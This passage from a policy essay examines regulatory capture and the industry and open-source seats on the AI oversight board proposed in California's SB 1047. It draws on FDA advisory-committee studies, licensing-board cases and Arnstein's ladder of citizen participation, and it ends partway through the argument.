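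Part of the explanation is that a few companies can organize more easily than millions of residents. Suppose a weaker audit rule saves five developers $20 million each and costs 40 million Californians $3 each in added risk (these numbers are invented). The developers gain $100 million and the public loses $120 million, so the change is a net loss. Each developer still has good reason to hire lobbyists, but a resident has little reason to spend an afternoon at a hearing to save $3.

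Stigler's main examples were occupational licenses and limits on truck weights, which protected established businesses from competitors. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022), the economist Sam Peltzman thinks Stigler's theory fits those cases but doesn't easily explain the health, safety and environmental rules that spread from the 1970s. Many of those rules imposed costs on industries that had fought them. An AI safety regulator would be more like an environmental agency than a trucking commission.

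But companies can also capture a regulator by weakening it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls this "corrosive capture" and argues that it has become the more plausible danger in recent decades. SB 1047's board would have been vulnerable to it because the board's only real power was to refuse rules. A member from a large developer might also have wanted to extend regulation, by voting to lower the compute threshold so that smaller competitors had to pay for audits too.

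People often allege capture on thin evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission. He wrote that the commission would see things more as the railroads did as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

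They think anyone who alleges capture should establish three things:

- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone to prove the claim wrong
- that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused a real part of the change

The test is hard to pass. Businesses lobbied the California Privacy Protection Agency to narrow its rules on automated decisions, and they stood to save hundreds of millions of dollars when it did so in 2025. This comes close to meeting the second and third conditions, although the governor and legislators had also pressed for changes. A critic would still have to show that the narrower rules left the public worse off, and people who thought the original draft went too far would dispute that.

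Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard may miss some real cases of capture. They argue that capture comes in degrees. They call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulator than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing the regulator. An industry seat that made AI rules somewhat too lenient would be weak capture at most, and the sensible response would be to change the seat and keep the regulator.

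### Capture in AI policy

Research on regulatory capture in AI usually starts with *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande. They interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how companies might capture it. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals.

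Fifteen of the 17 described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. A board seat would help companies set the agenda, since a member can raise subjects at every meeting. It would do little to limit the other three activities, which companies can continue from outside the board.

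These interviews record what informed people believe, so they can't show how often companies succeed. Later work has mostly added arguments about why AI regulation is vulnerable to capture. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) gives three reasons, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026): the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Law Proofing the Future* also warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may make capture more likely, because they know they lack expertise and turn to the dominant companies for advice.

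Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use their own safety work, including evaluations and benchmarks, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that the companies control. An industry member could do this in good faith. Someone who had spent years building a company's safety tests would naturally propose them as the state's standard, and the other members might have no other tests to compare them with.

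*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents influence from outside the AI industry as the greater concern. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that AI threatens the income of many other organized groups, including lawyers, teachers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Any of these groups could push a central regulator to restrict AI for reasons unrelated to safety. Keeping AI companies off the board would not solve that problem, and might make it worse if those groups gained seats themselves.

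None of this work proves capture of an AI regulator by Carpenter and Moss's standard, partly because there has been little binding regulation to capture, at least in the United States.

### Giving public-interest groups the same access

Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* (1991) that most remedies for capture also do serious damage to cooperation between regulators and companies. In their view, the two sides learn to cooperate by dealing with each other repeatedly and having some freedom to bargain, and the same conditions encourage capture. If a government rotates its officials or limits their discretion, it loses the relationships that made cooperation possible.

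Their analysis uses a simple game in which the company can comply or evade and the agency can be lenient or harsh. Suppose each side gets 3 points when the company complies and the agency is lenient, and 1 point when the company evades and the agency is harsh. If one side takes advantage of the other's cooperation, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

An agency that cares only about its own score gains 2 points by being harsh to a company that complies (5 instead of 3) and 1 point by punishing a company that evades (1 instead of 0). If the agency gives the company's score a weight of 10 percent and its own 90 percent, it gains only 1.5 by being harsh to a compliant company, but still gains 0.5 by punishing evasion. If the company's score has a weight of 30 percent, punishing evasion lowers the agency's weighted score by 0.5, so the agency does not punish it.

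A little sympathy for the companies it oversees can make it easier for a regulator to get their cooperation, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable. But nobody outside a sympathetic agency can tell when it has started ignoring violations.

They proposed adding a third party, a public-interest group that would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. A company would gain less by winning over the regulator, because the group could still enforce the law.

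SB 1047's board fell well short of this. It had no seat for a consumer or civil-society group, and its members could not sue anyone. The seat for an AI safety expert came closest, but the expert would have had one vote and no right to see a developer's unredacted safety plan.

The company might try to capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to compete for that group's place. Voters might choose the groups by supporting a party that names them, or each citizen might get a voucher to give to a group. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it works. A later critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objected that they underestimated how many subtle ways interest groups have to exert influence.

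Recent evidence from medicine supports that objection. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets advice on new drugs from committees of outside experts, which usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11 percent, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review.

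Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether these ties changed any votes, and the groups may need the money to do useful work. But drafters can't assume that a public-interest seat will be independent of industry. AI has similar overlaps. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large investment round and is also a major donor to AI safety organizations. His donations don't make those organizations biased toward Anthropic, but a law that gave one of them a seat should at least require it to publish its donors.

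### Who could have filled California's industry seat

SB 1047 reserved a seat for "a member of the artificial intelligence industry", but its ban on financial interests in regulated companies ruled out many of the people who best fit that description.

An employee of a covered developer could not have served, because a salary is a financial interest. Someone on unpaid leave would still have had a financial interest if they held shares or expected to return.

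A former employee could have qualified after selling any shares, which can be difficult because a private company usually decides when its staff may sell. Such a person would know how a laboratory works and could tell when a company was exaggerating the cost of a test. But the knowledge of anyone who left in 2024 would have been dated by January 2027, the board's first deadline for approving new rules. Confidentiality agreements could also have stopped the member from telling the board the details it most needed.

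The Governor could instead have chosen someone from a company too small for the law to cover, such as a firm that builds medical software on other companies' models. This person could have kept their job and held shares in the firm. They would have known how the rules affected customers, but would probably have known little about training a frontier model.

If her firm trained its own models, lowering the compute threshold could have brought it under the law, provided the models also met the cost test. She would then have had a financial interest in a regulated entity and lost her right to the seat. The rule meant to keep her impartial would therefore have given her another reason to vote against a lower threshold.

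A professor who had founded and sold an AI company could have brought both business experience and knowledge of current research. But AI laboratories often support academics with consulting fees, grants or free computing, and SB 1047 did not specify which of these counted as a financial interest. Such a professor could also have taken one of the two academic seats, so an industry seat would have added little.

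A trade association's lobbyist might have passed the financial test, because the association trains no models. The rule against taking instructions would have been a bigger obstacle, since lobbyists take instructions from member companies.

Even people outside the industry might have had trouble, because anyone with an ordinary stock index fund owns a small part of several companies that train frontier models. California's general ethics law exempts investments below $2,000 and diversified mutual funds, but SB 1047 didn't specify whether those exemptions applied.

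The seat could therefore have been filled, but not by anyone with current inside knowledge of a frontier developer, and that knowledge is the strongest reason for having the seat. SB 1047 combined two roles that federal ethics rules keep separate. Some outside advisers to US agencies serve as special government employees, who must give their independent judgement and obey conflict-of-interest laws. Others serve as representatives, who speak openly for a group and are exempt from most of those laws. The bill described the industry member as a representative but applied rules suited to an independent expert.

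### Four ways to limit industry members

Regulators in other fields have allowed industry members more openly and limited their power by other means.

State licensing boards limit industry membership the least. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth examined the membership rules of 1,790 occupational licensing boards in the United States. By law, 85 percent had to have a majority of members active in the profession they regulated.

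North Carolina's dental board shows what can go wrong with reserved seats. Six of its eight members had to be practicing dentists, and other dentists elected them. When people without a dental license began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. According to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and suppliers to stop, and it warned shopping malls about their tenants. Neither the consumer member nor the dental hygienist on the board took part in the investigation.

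The Federal Trade Commission accused North Carolina's dental board of breaking competition law, and the board replied that it was immune as a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that a board loses this immunity when active members of the market it regulates make up a "controlling number" of its decision-makers, unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and have no stake in the market. It must also make a decision itself, so an unused power to review is not enough.

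One industry vote out of nine would not have come close to controlling the board. SB 1047's ban on financial interests therefore went much further than this ruling required, and a limit on the number of industry members would have met the Court's concern. But it is unclear where that limit lies. Justice Samuel Alito asked in dissent whether a controlling number had to be a majority, and whether someone who left practice to serve a short term on the board and then returned was still active in the market. An AI company could raise the second question about an engineer who takes leave to serve on a board.

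A fixed cap avoids some of this uncertainty. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to regulate the firms that audit listed companies. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. All five work full-time and can't share in an accounting firm's profits, though they may keep a fixed pension from one. These rules let people with long careers in the industry serve while removing most of their financial reasons to favor it.

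The cap applies only to board members. Current and recently departed staff gave KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI regulator with a balanced board could have the same problem if an employee leaked its test questions to a developer.

The law requires the FDA's drug advisory committees to include a non-voting representative of drug manufacturers who is not directly affected by the matter under discussion. In April 2025 the agency announced that it would stop appointing company employees to its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. A non-voting seat suits the argument that regulators need information from industry, because someone who currently works in the industry can still explain why a proposed test wouldn't work.

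Other regulators let industry members vote but give public members a majority. The Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board writes rules for firms that trade state and local government bonds. Banks and securities firms held ten of its fifteen seats until Congress required a public majority in 2010. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, also has more public governors than industry governors.

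This design depends on who counts as a member of the public. The municipal board used to require public members to have been away from regulated firms for two years, and in 2020 it extended the period to five. A longer gap makes a member more independent but less familiar with current practice. Under a five-year rule, a public member appointed to an AI board at the end of 2026 would have left the industry before ChatGPT was released.

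| Design | Industry's votes | What it mainly guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing board run by practitioners, such as North Carolina's dental board | Six of eight | Rules written by people who don't understand the work | Members exclude their competitors unless the state supervises them |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Two of five, from people who are or were accountants | Industry control of the board | Staff leak information, and the other three members may defer to the accountants |
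| FDA drug committees | None; one non-voting seat | An industry vote deciding a close case | Voting members may have their own ties to companies |
| Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board | Fewer than half | Industry control through a voting majority | Some "public" members come from the industry |

Adding public members to a board doesn't by itself make it stricter. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared state medical boards from 1993 to 2003. Boards with more staff and more independence from the rest of state government disciplined doctors more often, but public oversight seemed to make no difference. Discipline rates are an imperfect measure, because a board can punish too many doctors as well as too few. Still, the result suggests that a legislature worried about a lenient AI board should consider the budget for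 investigators before it debates who gets the last few seats.

### Financial ties and votes

The best evidence on whether financial ties change votes also comes from the FDA's committees. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The committees were advising on drugs, and each drug's sponsor was the company behind it.

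The New York Times' *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that members overall had a 52 percent chance of voting for the sponsor. The chance was 63 percent for members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, and 84 percent for those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and a competitor were no more likely than others to favor the sponsor.

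Two earlier studies, one of them for the FDA, had found no significant link between advisers' financial ties and their votes. According to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), Pham-Kanter found one because she had far more data. She could not show that the money caused the votes, since a company may choose advisers who already favor its drug.

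A few biased votes may also leave the committee's decision unchanged, according to research described in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015). The committees themselves do seem to matter. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that 88 percent of the FDA's actions matched its committees' votes, though the agency might have made many of the same decisions anyway.

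SB 1047 treated every tie alike, but Pham-Kanter's results are evidence against doing so. She told Relias Media that a simple count of financial ties would exclude good people along with bad ones. For a decision about one company, such as whether its auditor broke the rules, someone who had advised three competing developers might be a safer choice than someone who had advised only that company.

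Her finding about multiple ties probably doesn't carry over to decisions that affect every developer. A drug company's competitor may be happy to see the drug fail, so a member with ties to both has reasons to vote either way. But if the board is deciding whether to make audits stricter, all the large developers might prefer the cheaper rule, and a member's ties to three of them would all favor the same vote. Recusal would not help, because the member would have to sit out nearly every important vote. A non-voting seat would let the board hear from someone who still works at a frontier developer without giving that person a say in the result.

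## Seats reserved for open-source developers

SB 1047's board would have had a seat for "a member of the open-source community", separate from the industry seat. An engineer from a company that keeps its models on its own servers might know a lot about AI but still miss how a rule affects someone who gives a model away.

### Why open-source developers have separate concerns

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, add a filter or close a customer's account. A developer who publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) gives up that control, because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using and changing it. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and people soon uploaded more than 600 modified versions to the hosting platform Hugging Face, according to the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. (The alliance is an association of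 companies, universities and other groups that promotes open AI.)

The version of SB 1047 that the alliance opposed would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it, which nobody can do to copies on other people's computers. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) limited the requirement to copies that the developer controls, and told the open-source community to "rest easy" about kill switches in the models they download. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 later dropped the shutdown requirement.

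A harder problem remained, because developers had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A closed developer can watch how customers use its model and stop them, but an open one has to predict what strangers will do. In a letter to Senator Wiener, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group.)

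The comparison is weak for the harms that SB 1047 covered. A word processor hardly makes a kidnapper more capable, whereas the bill concerned models that materially help someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Developers also cannot recall a model once it is released, which is a reason to check it more carefully beforehand. An open-source board member would have had to answer that argument as well as make the opposite one.

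The last concern is political access. House Science Committee Democrats warned in a letter on SB 1047 that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulatory process to protect their power. They wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to comply safely too. A Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished, complained that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had seats on a new AI safety board while start-ups weren't "at the table".

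### What open-source groups said about the seat

These concerns could justify a seat, but the main open-source groups asked for other things. The AI Alliance wanted exceptions for open-source developers and duties limited to what developers can control. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wanted clearer definitions and a law requiring the regulator to consult the open-source community and others when it updated its thresholds. The Assembly committee added the seat in its amendments.

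The groups said very little about the seat afterwards. The three organizations wrote their letter in August, five weeks after the seat appeared in the July text, and did not mention it. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), published after the bill passed, did not mention the seat either, but objected to the board's power over thresholds. It complained that the bill did not require the thresholds to change as AI proved safe.

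That objection was only partly right. The final bill required a revision every year and directed the Government Operations Agency to consider the open-source community's input. This was much of what the August letter had requested, but the bill didn't require a higher threshold in response to a good safety record.

Context Fund had attacked the July board as politically controlled and made no exception for the open-source member. It is unclear why open-source groups were otherwise silent about the seat. They may have thought one vote would matter little, or been too busy with liability to care who sat on the board.

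### Five groups in one community

The California Legislature's July text defined an open-source model as one that is "made freely available" and that people may freely modify and redistribute. It did not define the open-source community. The final text kept the seat but dropped the definition of an open-source model.

The choice of definition could exclude the biggest participants. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face thought the July definition was too narrow, since many developers release models with some legal or technical limits. They suggested working with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. The initiative has said that Meta's Llama license is not open source because it restricts who may use the models and for what. A definition that strict would exclude the flagship models of Meta, which under a broad definition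 was one of the community's most important members in 2024.

Even people who agree on the definition can want different things from a regulator.

| Group | What it would usually want | Where it may conflict with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who maintain software tools | No legal duties for code they give away | Companies that rely on the tools may want the volunteers to document and test them |
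| Academics | Access to weights, so that they can study strong models | Their research may reveal dangers that lead to stricter rules for everyone else |
| Start-ups that build on open-weight models | Free models and no duties for adapting them | Large releasers may want the start-ups to answer for the adapted versions |
| Large firms that release weights | No responsibility for what other people do with their models | Start-ups would then carry more of the responsibility |
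| Hosting platforms | No duty to check every upload | Developers may want the platform to remove dangerous or stolen copies |

Suppose a large firm spends $200 million training a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations, then releases the weights. A start-up spends $5 million adapting the model to look for security flaws, using 5 × 10^24 operations (these numbers are invented). Under the July text, the large firm would still have been responsible for the adapted version, because responsibility passed to the start-up only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

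If the regulator lowered that fine-tuning threshold to 4 × 10^24, the start-up would become responsible, which would help the large firm and hurt the start-up. Both could honestly tell the open-source member that they were defending open source. The large firm could say that releasing weights had become too risky, and the start-up could say that it couldn't afford the safety tests. An academic who studied misuse might support the large firm, on the grounds that the start-up knows best what it changed.

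The two companies would both support raising the main threshold above 2 × 10^26, because the law would then cover neither of them. The industry member would probably support it too. The open-source community would therefore give its member the clearest instructions on votes where the industry member would already vote the same way.

### The market in late 2026

Choosing a member has become harder since 2024. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai now release many of the strongest open-weight models, and that people in Silicon Valley disagree about how to respond to the latest wave. California could regulate what these companies sell in the state, but it would struggle to collect a penalty from one with no staff or money in the United States. A governor would also be unlikely to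 appoint an employee of one of these companies, so in practice the seat could represent Californians who use Chinese models but not the people who make them.

Meta was the obvious large American candidate for such a seat in 2024. Llama 3 had been downloaded about 20 million times by that August, when Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was worried about the bill's effect on "open source innovation". But in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and it has since released both closed and open-weight models. A company that releases both has mixed interests, since a rule that makes it harder to release weights could hurt the competitors of its closed models.

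Hugging Face would have been a more neutral choice before September 2026, when the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. The platform hosts more than three million models from many developers, and it joined Mozilla in speaking for open-source developers on SB 1047.

*It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down $500 million from Nvidia the year before, which would have bought about 7 percent of the company at the $7 billion valuation on offer. Delangue had called the "concentration of power" the biggest risk in AI. Yet Hugging Face itself approached Nvidia about a sale this summer because it wanted more resources and greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*.

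Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will not require its users to buy Nvidia chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

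Even if Nvidia keeps its promises, a board member from Hugging Face would work for a company with a large stake in the rules. Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the platform, as Lilly notes. It also backs OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are closed. SB 1047's ban on financial interests would probably have disqualified a Hugging Face employee with Nvidia shares from the seat if Nvidia trained a covered model or ran a large enough computing cluster.

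Large companies and open-source groups sometimes take joint public positions. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favor of open weights that Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Dell and Mozilla had also signed. The signatories agreed that open weights are valuable, but a board member couldn't infer from that how to vote on who should pay for safety tests.

### Ways to choose the member

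SB 1047 let the governor choose the open-source member, subject to Senate confirmation. This method is quick, and voters know who is responsible. But because the bill did not define the open-source community, the governor could have chosen almost anyone who had published some code, including an engineer who had spent most of her career at a closed AI company. A governor could have used the seat to add a second industry member, and large companies could have lobbied for someone friendly to them.

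The law could instead let open-source foundations nominate candidates. The foundations know who does useful work, but many depend on companies for money. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, whose founding members and collaborators included Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, along with chip companies such as AMD and Intel. Mozilla gets most of its revenue from a search deal with Google, which trains frontier models. EleutherAI's early donors included Hugging Face and another AI company, Stability AI. These ties don't prove that a foundation would nominate whomever its donors wanted, but a company that disliked a candidate could use them to object.

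An election would give ordinary developers a direct say if the state could decide who may vote. Hugging Face has about 18 million registered users, but most of them presumably live outside California, and a company could easily create thousands of accounts. The state could limit the vote to people who have contributed to a well-known project. However, many contributors to the largest projects are paid by companies, so company employees would have many of the votes.

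Whoever decides which candidates are eligible can also affect the result. In its 2025 board election, the Open Source Initiative disqualified two candidates who were campaigning to reform it, because they had not signed its board agreement in the required form. Rules like that may have a good purpose, but losing candidates will suspect the people who enforce them.

Choosing the member by lot would make it difficult to buy influence over them in advance, because nobody would know who would be chosen. But companies would try to get their own people into the pool. A company whose employees made up 30 percent of the pool would have a 30 percent chance of getting the seat. Letting the governor dismiss the member at will would make this worse, because a governor who favored the company could dismiss the member and draw again. Over three draws, the chance of choosing a company employee at least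 once would be 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent. A volunteer chosen by lot might also lack the time for the work or have no interest in it.

A combination would be harder to manipulate. Several foundations with different donors could each nominate two or three people and publish who funds them, and the state could draw one name by lot for a fixed term. A company would then have to influence several foundations to improve its chances much, and the governor could not keep drawing until a preferred candidate came up.

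### The advisory committee of 2024

Until August 2024, SB 1047 also contained a body that could have held all five groups at once. The July text from the California Legislature told the Frontier Model Division to appoint and consult an advisory committee for open-source AI, and gave the committee three tasks:

- issue guidelines for evaluating open-source models that cannot cause or enable critical harms
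- advise the Legislature on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that the bill didn't cover
- advise the division on future policies and legislation affecting open-source AI

Wiener's press release on the California State Senate website described the committee as a council to "advocate for and support" safe open-source development, which is a friendlier role than overseeing it. Two of the committee's three tasks concerned models that were harmless or outside the law, so it would have spent much of its time on developers who had little to fear from the regulator. The first task was also slightly circular, because a developer would need to evaluate a model before knowing whether the guidelines applied to it.

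The third task was more useful. The committee could have told the division, for example, that a proposed fine-tuning threshold would help large firms at the expense of start-ups, and reported that its members disagreed. A single board member can also describe a disagreement, but then has to cast one vote.

The text did not specify the committee's size or who should sit on it. The division would have chosen the members, so an official who disliked criticism could have appointed people who agreed with the division. The committee was removed in August along with the division that would have appointed it, which left only the seat and the Agency's duty to consider the community's input.

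### Writing the protection into the law

The August exemption for anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning probably mattered more to people who adapt open models than the seat did. Only a later Legislature could have lowered that figure. Calvin explained that only a developer's own fine-tuning counted, so the millions others had already spent on a downloaded model would not have counted toward the limit.

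The start-up in the earlier example, which spent $5 million, would have been exempt under the final text no matter how far the regulator lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would therefore no longer have needed the open-source member's vote on that question. A statutory exemption also gives investors more certainty than a board member's future vote.

The exemption did much less for the firms that release models. They would still have had to take care over modified versions, and the AI Alliance had argued that compliance costs might discourage companies from releasing weights. If that happened, the exemption would not help the start-up, because it could no longer get the model to adapt.

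The public might also have regretted a threshold that the regulator couldn't lower. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million and 10^25 cost $10 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, $10 million would buy 10^26 operations, the bill's original threshold for a whole new model. The California Legislature had also provided for the dollar figure to rise with inflation. And the Assembly committee had pointed out in June that a small amount of fine-tuning can start to change a model's behavior, so a cheap modification isn't necessarily harmless.

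An open-source member would be most useful for rules that legislators did not foresee. For instance, the Agency might draft an audit rule requiring every developer to hand over a year of user logs. A developer that only publishes weights has no such logs, because other people run the model. An open-source member would probably notice this immediately and could vote against the rule until the Agency fixed it. The Agency's staff might also learn this by consulting developers, but only if they included open-source ones.

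Exemptions also depend on careful drafting. The final text made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, which included copies fine-tuned below the compute threshold at a cost of more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither that kind of derivative nor a new covered model, so it was unclear whether anyone would have been responsible for it. The drafters probably meant only to spare whoever did the fine-tuning, and a court might have read the text that way. But the Agency and the board could not have corrected the definition, even if all nine board members had agreed it was a mistake.

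## How much influence a reserved seat gives

The open-source and industry members of SB 1047's board would each have had one of nine votes. Voting theorists measure a vote's power by how often it would change the result, which depends on how the other members vote.

### One vote in nine

The text that the California Legislature passed did not specify how many votes the board needed to approve a rule, so this estimate uses a simple majority of five. If all nine members attend, the open-source member decides the result only when the other eight split four to four. Those eight can vote in 2^8 = 256 ways, and 70 of these are even splits. If each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of an even split is 70/256, or about 27 percent.

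The member would be on the winning side much more often than that, about 64 percent of the time. But someone with no vote who guessed each result by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so counting wins exaggerates a member's influence.

The assumptions also favor a high estimate of the seat's influence. Rules usually reach a board after months of staff work, and most members may already be inclined to approve them. If each of the other eight members votes yes 80 percent of the time, the chance of an even split falls to 70 × 0.8^4 × 0.2^4, or about 5 percent.

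Members appointed by the same person may also vote alike. The governor would have chosen five of the nine. If those five always voted together, the votes of the four members chosen by the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would never change the outcome.

Requiring six votes would give those four members some power when the governor's five members support a rule, because the rule would need one more vote. Each of the four would then decide the result if the other three voted no, which happens one time in eight if each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The governor's members could still block any rule, because the other four cannot reach six votes without them. If all nine vote independently, the higher requirement slightly reduces everyone's power, since each member then decides the result 56 times in 256, or about 22 percent of the time.

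The governor's five appointees included the industry and open-source members. If those members always voted as he wished, their seats would add to his power without giving their groups any.

Suppose a simple majority is enough and the open-source member votes independently, while the governor's other four appointees vote together. Her vote decides the result only when all four legislative appointees oppose that bloc, which happens one time in 16. If the industry member also votes independently, each of the two decides the result 5 times in 32, or about 16 percent of the time. Their votes would therefore have affected the result only if they were willing to defy the governor, who could have dismissed them at will.

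### Influence without the deciding vote

A member who expects to lose a vote can still change the rule beforehand, most easily if they can see the evidence. Suppose the staff conclude in their summary that a model is safe to leave outside the law. The full test results might show that the testers left the developer's safeguards on, although anyone who downloads the model can remove them. An open-source member would know to look for this, but would need the full results to find it.

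A reserved seat's influence also depends on who controls the agenda. Under SB 1047, the governor's executive officer would probably have decided what the board discussed and when. If any two members could add an item, the open-source and industry members could together force a discussion of a badly drafted definition.

A member who publishes a dissent can show outsiders what the majority got wrong, but the majority can ignore it. Requiring the majority to answer in writing makes that harder. For example, if the open-source member objects that a developer cannot hand over user logs it never had, the majority would have to explain how that developer could comply. Members who can't think of an answer have a good reason to fix the rule, especially if a judge might later read both the dissent and the answer.

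Board work takes time. At the $100 a day that Proposition 24 set for California's privacy board, a member who worked five days a month would earn $6,000 a year. An employee of a large company might be able to do this work as part of the job, while a volunteer who maintains free software would have to do it in the evenings. Pay would help the volunteer keep up with the reading, and an analyst working for the member could check the staff's calculations.

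SB 1047's section on the board gave individual members none of these rights and no staff. The board might have adopted such rules itself, but the majority could have repealed them once a dissenting member became inconvenient.

### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways officials involved residents in American cities in the 1960s by how much power the residents gained. It is the best-known method for distinguishing real participation from token participation. Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal program to rebuild poor neighborhoods.

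Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials use meetings to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because residents can listen and speak but officials keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which residents can bargain with officials, outvote them or run the program themselves.

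Her example of placation was a public board that included a few hand-picked poor people. She wrote that they could be "easily outvoted and outfoxed" if they answered to no constituency and held a minority of the seats. SB 1047's open-source seat fits this description closely, because no open-source group would have had the right to question or replace the member.

But a minority can have real power on her ladder. In Philadelphia, residents rejected the city's plan to give them a weak advisory role and wrote their own version, which the city adopted word for word. Their organization received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which it used to hire planners and organizers and to pay its leaders $7 a meeting. The committee could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any disagreement with the residents. The council could still reject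 the plan, but the residents thought they had enough neighborhood support to bargain with the council.

At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about a neighborhood that was half Black and half white, the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for the Black district. When Black representatives objected, a city official gave a long technical answer about land and costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers at the meeting knew that the same money could have paid for a fairer division. The representatives were elected, but they had no expert of their own to question the official's figures. A volunteer on an AI board could have the same trouble with a testing team's explanation of its results.

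Critics think the ladder overemphasizes power. Tritter and McCallum (2006), in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, drew on health services in five countries and argued that patients and professionals know different things, which a ranking by power leaves out. They added that some people value taking part for its own sake. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, wrote that Arnstein saw participation with "an activist's eye" and made the lower five rungs seem illegitimate. *User involvement in regulation*, a study of how England's health and social care regulator uses patients in inspections, supports looking at what their involvement changes as well as who holds power.

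Arnstein anticipated some of this. She warned that neither residents nor officials were a single bloc, and that in practice the ladder might have 150 rungs without sharp distinctions between them.

The ladder also needs correcting for use on an AI regulator, because Arnstein was writing about poor people whom governments had excluded and treated more power for them as progress. A company that trains frontier models would reach her top rung by running its own regulator, which is capture. Her conditions can still help determine whether a seat has power, but not whether the group holding it deserves more.

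The questions below combine those conditions with her critics' interest in knowledge and results.

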